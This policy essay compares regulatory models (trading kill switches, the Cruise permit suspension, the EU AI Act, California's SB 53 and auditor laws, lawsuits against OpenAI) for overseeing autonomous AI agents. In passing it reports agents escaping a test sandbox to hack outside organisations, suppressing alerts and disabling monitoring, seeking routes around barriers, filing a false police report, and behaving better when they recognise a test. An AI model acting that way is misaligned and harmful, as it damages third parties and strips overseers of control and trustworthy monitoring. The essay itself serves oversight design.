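Most of the incidents of 2026 did limited damage, so society could tolerate them. Regulators cannot assume that future incidents will be as limited, because an agent with the right access could delete a hospital's records or publish stolen ones in a few seconds. The harm an agent could do depends on its abilities and on the tools and passwords it has, so the number of people using it is a poor measure of the danger.

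Platform law covers services that companies offer to the public, but an AI model may be most dangerous before its release. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes these safeguards during experiments and training (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

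Investigations are too slow as well. The attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days, so something else has to stop an agent while it is still doing harm.

Regulators also usually deal with features that a company chose. X decided to sell its blue checkmark, so the European Commission could ask the company to justify the design and then to change it. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and there was no feature to withdraw. A developer can retrain a model that misbehaves, but behaving well in one test does not guarantee that it will do so in the next. A regulator therefore has to judge the company's precautions as well as its decisions.

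| Platform practice | Problem with autonomous AI | What oversight would need |
|---|---|---|
| Strict duties start at a set number of users | One agent can do great harm in one action | Duties that depend on a system's abilities and access |
| Rules apply to services offered to the public | Agents can attack outsiders during internal tests | Rules for training, testing and internal use |
| The regulator investigates, then orders a change | The harm may be over within hours | Automatic limits and a rehearsed stop, with the investigation afterwards |
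| The regulator examines the company's design choices | Nobody may have chosen the behaviour | Tests of what the system does, and proof that the company can contain it |
| The company decides which systems to assess | It may leave out the most dangerous one | A full list of running systems, with outsiders choosing what to test |
| The regulator orders the company to preserve records | Agents may avoid or tamper with monitoring | Complete records that agents cannot alter |

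The last row describes a real problem. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Some of these requirements are familiar from securities trading and self-driving cars, where regulators already oversee software that acts without a person approving each step.

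### Trading limits and the kill function

Trading algorithms send orders too quickly for anyone to approve them individually, so regulators require automatic checks. In 2010, the US SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which covers brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give their customers access. Before orders reach the exchange, the broker's systems must block any that would take the customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders.

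The broker must generally keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control, so that a customer can't turn them off to trade faster. The broker must also review the checks regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million, so a legal duty to have limits doesn't ensure that they work.

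The European Union also requires an off switch. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise it might have to cancel all its orders to stop the faulty ones. Its monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, whereas OpenAI's target for notifying its staff is 30 minutes.

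A kill function cannot undo completed trades, so limits applied before each trade matter more when trading is fast. The same is true of an agent that pays a company's bills. Suppose the payment system refuses any payment above $1,000 and any that would bring the total for the past hour above $10,000. If the agent goes wrong and staff take three hours to notice, the company can lose at most $30,000. Without these limits, it could lose all the money in the account.

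This works because payments, like share orders, have a size that a computer can check, which many other actions lack. A command that deletes a temporary file can look almost the same as one that deletes a customer database, and a 50-word e-mail may confirm a meeting or reveal a password. For these actions, the nearest equivalent of a trading limit is a restriction on access. An agent that can't open the customer database can't delete it, whatever command it writes.

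Orders also reach an exchange through a small number of gateways, and a faulty trading algorithm does not try other routes, whereas AI agents have repeatedly looked for them. A limit on an agent is therefore only as effective as the barrier that stops it from acting by another route. Even so, most of what the trading rules require would suit AI agents: limits that the agent cannot change, an immediate stop, a record of who is responsible for each action, and mandatory sign-off by a senior person.

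### California's suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but nobody at Cruise had intended the car to do it with a person underneath.

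On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate driverless cars, with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not initially shown officials the footage of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver, and within days it stopped its driverless service in other states.

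Cruise needed permission to run driverless cars on the road, so the DMV could suspend them without first winning a court case or proving that Cruise had meant any harm. Cruise then had to satisfy the regulator before those cars could return. An AI company under investigation, by contrast, can usually carry on until somebody proves a breach. The suspension was also limited to cars without a driver, and Cruise could keep testing with one. A regulator might similarly let AI agents continue with a person approving their actions.

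The suspension still came 22 days after the crash, and the dispute over the footage shows how much a regulator depends on the company's own account. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree, because a break-in is harder to notice than a crash.

Driverless cars are easier to regulate than AI agents in other ways too. A car has one task, to reach its destination without hitting anything, so its operator can count crashes per million miles and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. An agent may write software in the morning and answer customers in the afternoon, and nobody has a unit like the mile that covers both kinds of work. Suspending an agent is also harder than parking a car, because the agent may have left programs running on other people's computers.

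The system's rules on testing are the part that transfers best to autonomous AI. A company needs a permit to test a driverless car on California's public roads, where the car could hit somebody, but not on a closed private track. OpenAI meant its July test environment to be closed too, but agents found a way out. A regulator following the same logic would require permission for a test unless the developer had shown that the environment was closed.

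### Article 14 and the Commission's new powers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires a stop function in *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, spot unusual behaviour, and disregard or reverse their output. These people must also be able to interrupt a system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

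The last phrase is an improvement on a bare off switch, because a sudden halt can itself be dangerous. Article 14 also requires providers to take account of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But the earlier evidence on human approval suggests that designing a system to allow effective oversight doesn't guarantee it.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will not apply to many agents, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what a system is for. A general coding agent is not high-risk just because it could break into a bank. The Act also largely exempts research, testing and development done before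 a system reaches the market.

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act classifies as posing *systemic risk*, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. It can also order the restrictions and recalls described earlier.

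This comes closer to meeting the requirements in the table, because the duties depend on what a model can do rather than how many people use it, and outsiders not chosen by the company can examine it. It is less clear how far the powers cover tests of a model that a company has not yet put on the European market. The powers also concern the company that develops a model, while whether a hospital gives its agent too many passwords is mostly a matter for the hospital and, if the system is high-risk, for the postponed rules.

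### Incident reports and auditors in California

California's SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models. Under the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, an incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from such use. Companies must report a critical incident within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

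Few of this year's incidents would have met the law's high threshold for harm. The law also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as a critical incident, but only if this happens outside a test of that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. San Jose Inside's *Newsom Changes Mind on AI, Orders CA Agencies to Develop Safety Plans* reports that advocates of tighter rules want a lower threshold, so that the law covers incidents like the recent hackings.

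The Medicare break-in shows how much the reporting threshold matters. Under a 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. But the break-in might not have met the threshold, because nobody was injured. Even if it had, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California, not the owner of the portal. A duty to warn victims would be at least as useful as a duty to report to a regulator, since only the victim can repair its own systems.

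The public will learn little from these reports. The state exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Some secrecy is justified, because attackers could learn from a detailed report about a weakness that nobody has fixed. But researchers will find it hard to tell from combined figures whether a particular company is improving.

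*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. The law responds to the concern that legislators may fix bad policies in place if they act too early, but could leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait. Illinois and New York have adopted similar frameworks. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen outside assessment and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

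An early version of SB 53 went further on outside checks. It would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this to meet objections to the bill, according to the California State Assembly. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors instead. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they fit together:

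- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest could be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign staff who were responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months.
- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, which the state approves.

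Newsom later ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, but under one of them an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability. This gives companies a reason to hire an auditor and to choose the one most likely to approve.

The federal government requires less. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access to their most capable models for 30 days before wider release. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), the period was 90 days until the industry objected, and no company needs approval to release a model. A 30-day review could reveal a dangerous ability before the public can use the model, but it comes too late to prevent harm that agents do while the developer is still testing them.

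### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

The main American attempt at self-regulation is the accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes it as a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

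A voluntary accord can come faster than a law. Six companies agreed to this one within months of the July attack, while Congress passed nothing. It may also set a standard of care that courts later use to decide whether a company was careless. But a company can leave when the commitments become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its own pledge to pause, and the accord does not bind companies that did not sign.

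California has tried to use existing law. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on two old legal grounds. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that its tests are a *public nuisance*, an activity that unreasonably harms a community or a large number of people. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Bonta said, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple," and that companies should not build or test dangerous things without safeguards.

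The complaint argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. Nobody at OpenAI chose what the agents did, but the complaint holds that this does not matter because the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and pointed to its published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

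The other laboratories may also face legal action. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups had prepared a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They want a court order, not money. Their list of incidents includes a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

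Civil penalties alone would barely affect OpenAI unless a court counted violations broadly. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times' *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI bodies named, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spent each day searching its records. If the court instead treated a misleading statement as one violation for each of a million users, one defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

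Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged practices, but the profit from a test with no customers is hard to measure. An order to change how the company tests could matter more. A judge would then in effect act as a small regulator for one company, supervising its sandboxes and monitoring software, probably with help from outside experts.

The case has already brought out the figure of more than 80 losses of control, which according to KPBS was higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly. California obtained the figure because it could demand answers, although it complains that the company has provided little else.

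### The case for existing law

Those who think existing law is enough can argue that it holds companies responsible for the harm they cause, so legislators do not have to predict how the technology will develop. A detailed rule written in 2024 might have covered chatbots thoroughly but missed agents, whereas breaking into a computer is illegal whether a person or an agent does it. A company that expects to pay for the damage also has a reason to find the cheapest effective precaution, and it knows more about its systems than any official.

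New rules can also conflict. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed California's two audit laws because they set up a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A company could have to pay for several slightly different audits of the same thing.

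OpenAI's leaders have made a related argument for resilience, comparing AI to the car, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws without stopping people from driving (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). The comparison partly weakens the conclusion that existing law is enough, since traffic laws and seat belt rules were new laws, and California requires permits for driverless cars. OpenAI itself supported both audit laws and has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

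Existing law mostly takes effect after the harm is done. California sued 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a ruling could take years. The threat of a lawsuit can still make companies careful in advance, within the limits of liability described earlier.

Another gap arises when an AI agent does something nobody chose. Laws against hacking generally punish people who gain access intentionally. The June executive order directs federal prosecutors to prioritise cases against those who use AI to break into computers. This suits cases where a criminal sends an agent to steal data, but fits poorly when a company assigns a harmless task and the agent breaks in on its own. Negligence claims do not require intent, but a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, and the industry has few settled standards to guide that decision.

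### The case for independent audit

An audit can find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by outsiders they select. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Specialist auditors could also keep up with the technology more easily than a government department that has to compete with AI companies for staff.

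A government can also require audits without first deciding which models are too dangerous, which is the hardest choice in licensing. If auditors report to the regulator, officials will have better evidence when they do have to decide.

Auditors who depend on an AI developer for their next contract have a reason not to upset it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reports. There are only a few large developers, so an auditor that loses one as a client may lose much of its work.

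Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer. It finds a serious weakness and expects a 30% chance that reporting it bluntly will lose the client for five years. The expected cost of the blunt report is $3 million. A gentler report costs the auditor nothing unless something goes wrong and investigators trace it back to the audit. An honest auditor may still write the blunt report, but oversight should not depend on its willingness to accept that expected loss.

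Auditors need access as well as payment. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that METR said it had only "limited access" during an earlier evaluation. A company that controls access can punish an auditor by withholding it, even if someone else pays the auditor. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). This would let them see tests as they happen, but evaluators who work in the same office as a company's staff for months may adopt the staff's assumptions.

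The report that Newsom commissioned aims to prevent audits from becoming mere regulatory theatre, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). It proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies. Auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. If officials assigned the work, the auditor in the example could no longer lose a client by being blunt, so the expected cost of being blunt would fall from $3 million to zero.

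Auditors' careers are harder to separate from the companies they audit. The 12-month rule in AB 1405 covers people who move from a company to its auditor, but an auditor may also hope to be hired by the company later, which matters in a field this small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't mean that either man shaded his advice, but they show how few people have the relevant knowledge and how many of them the companies can afford to employ.

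Government testers face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Using both government and private auditors would help, because a president and an AI company will seldom want to hide the same fault.

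California could measure how much payment affects auditors' findings by giving the same model to two auditors, one hired by the developer and one assigned by the state, without telling either about the other. If the assigned auditors consistently reported more serious weaknesses, the state would have good reason to assign all auditors. Officials could also plant known faults in a test environment and record which auditors found and plainly described them.

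Even a perfectly independent audit describes a system at only one point in time. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's test environment in June would have been no help in July unless someone was required to check the environment again before the tests restarted.

### The case for permission

A rule that requires permission deals with this directly, because a company can't proceed until someone outside it agrees. Like the driverless car permit, it makes the company show that it has taken adequate precautions, instead of making the regulator prove that it hasn't. It is also the only one of these approaches that could reliably let a regulator act before a first disaster. Audits can allow this too if someone has the power to act on the findings, but they are then part of a licensing system.

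California's November report goes some way toward this. It proposes independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It would also let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap has to apply before or during the work, since a later fine would not remove the successor. An earlier Californian ballot proposal, which the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, would have created a state commission with authority over frontier AI companies.

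The strongest objection is that officials may not know which models to refuse. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Testers may then miss an ability before release, or the model may behave better because it recognises a test. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the model in high-risk settings. Refusing or delaying a model also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an attack.

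Whether requiring permission is worth the delay depends heavily on how well reviewers can detect danger. Suppose a review delays a release by a month at a cost of $50 million, and a dangerous release would do $100 billion of harm. If reviewers catch half of the dangerous models, the review is worthwhile when more than one release in 1,000 is dangerous. If they catch only one in 20, it is worthwhile when more than one release in 100 is dangerous. Supporters and opponents of licensing could agree on every principle and still disagree because they estimate these numbers differently.

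Officials could also grant permission as a favour. The June order against Anthropic gave few reasons, and a licensing office could refuse models with as little explanation. Large companies can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than small ones, so licensing might protect the companies it was meant to restrain. A national permit requirement would not bind developers abroad.

A permit for dangerous activities would avoid some of these problems. Officials would judge a specific plan, such as running agents with strong hacking abilities and their safeguards switched off, rather than a whole model. They could check whether there was any route to the internet, where the logs were kept, who was on call at night, and how long the last rehearsed shutdown took. These things are easier to establish than whether a model is safe, and most can be measured. Public bodies would need the permit too,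 since AISI's agents also acted against real organisations in July.

This narrower permit would not cover a model whose hacking ability surprised its developer during an ordinary test, unless the developer had to stop and apply as soon as it noticed. It would have covered the July tests, though, because OpenAI would have needed permission to restart them.
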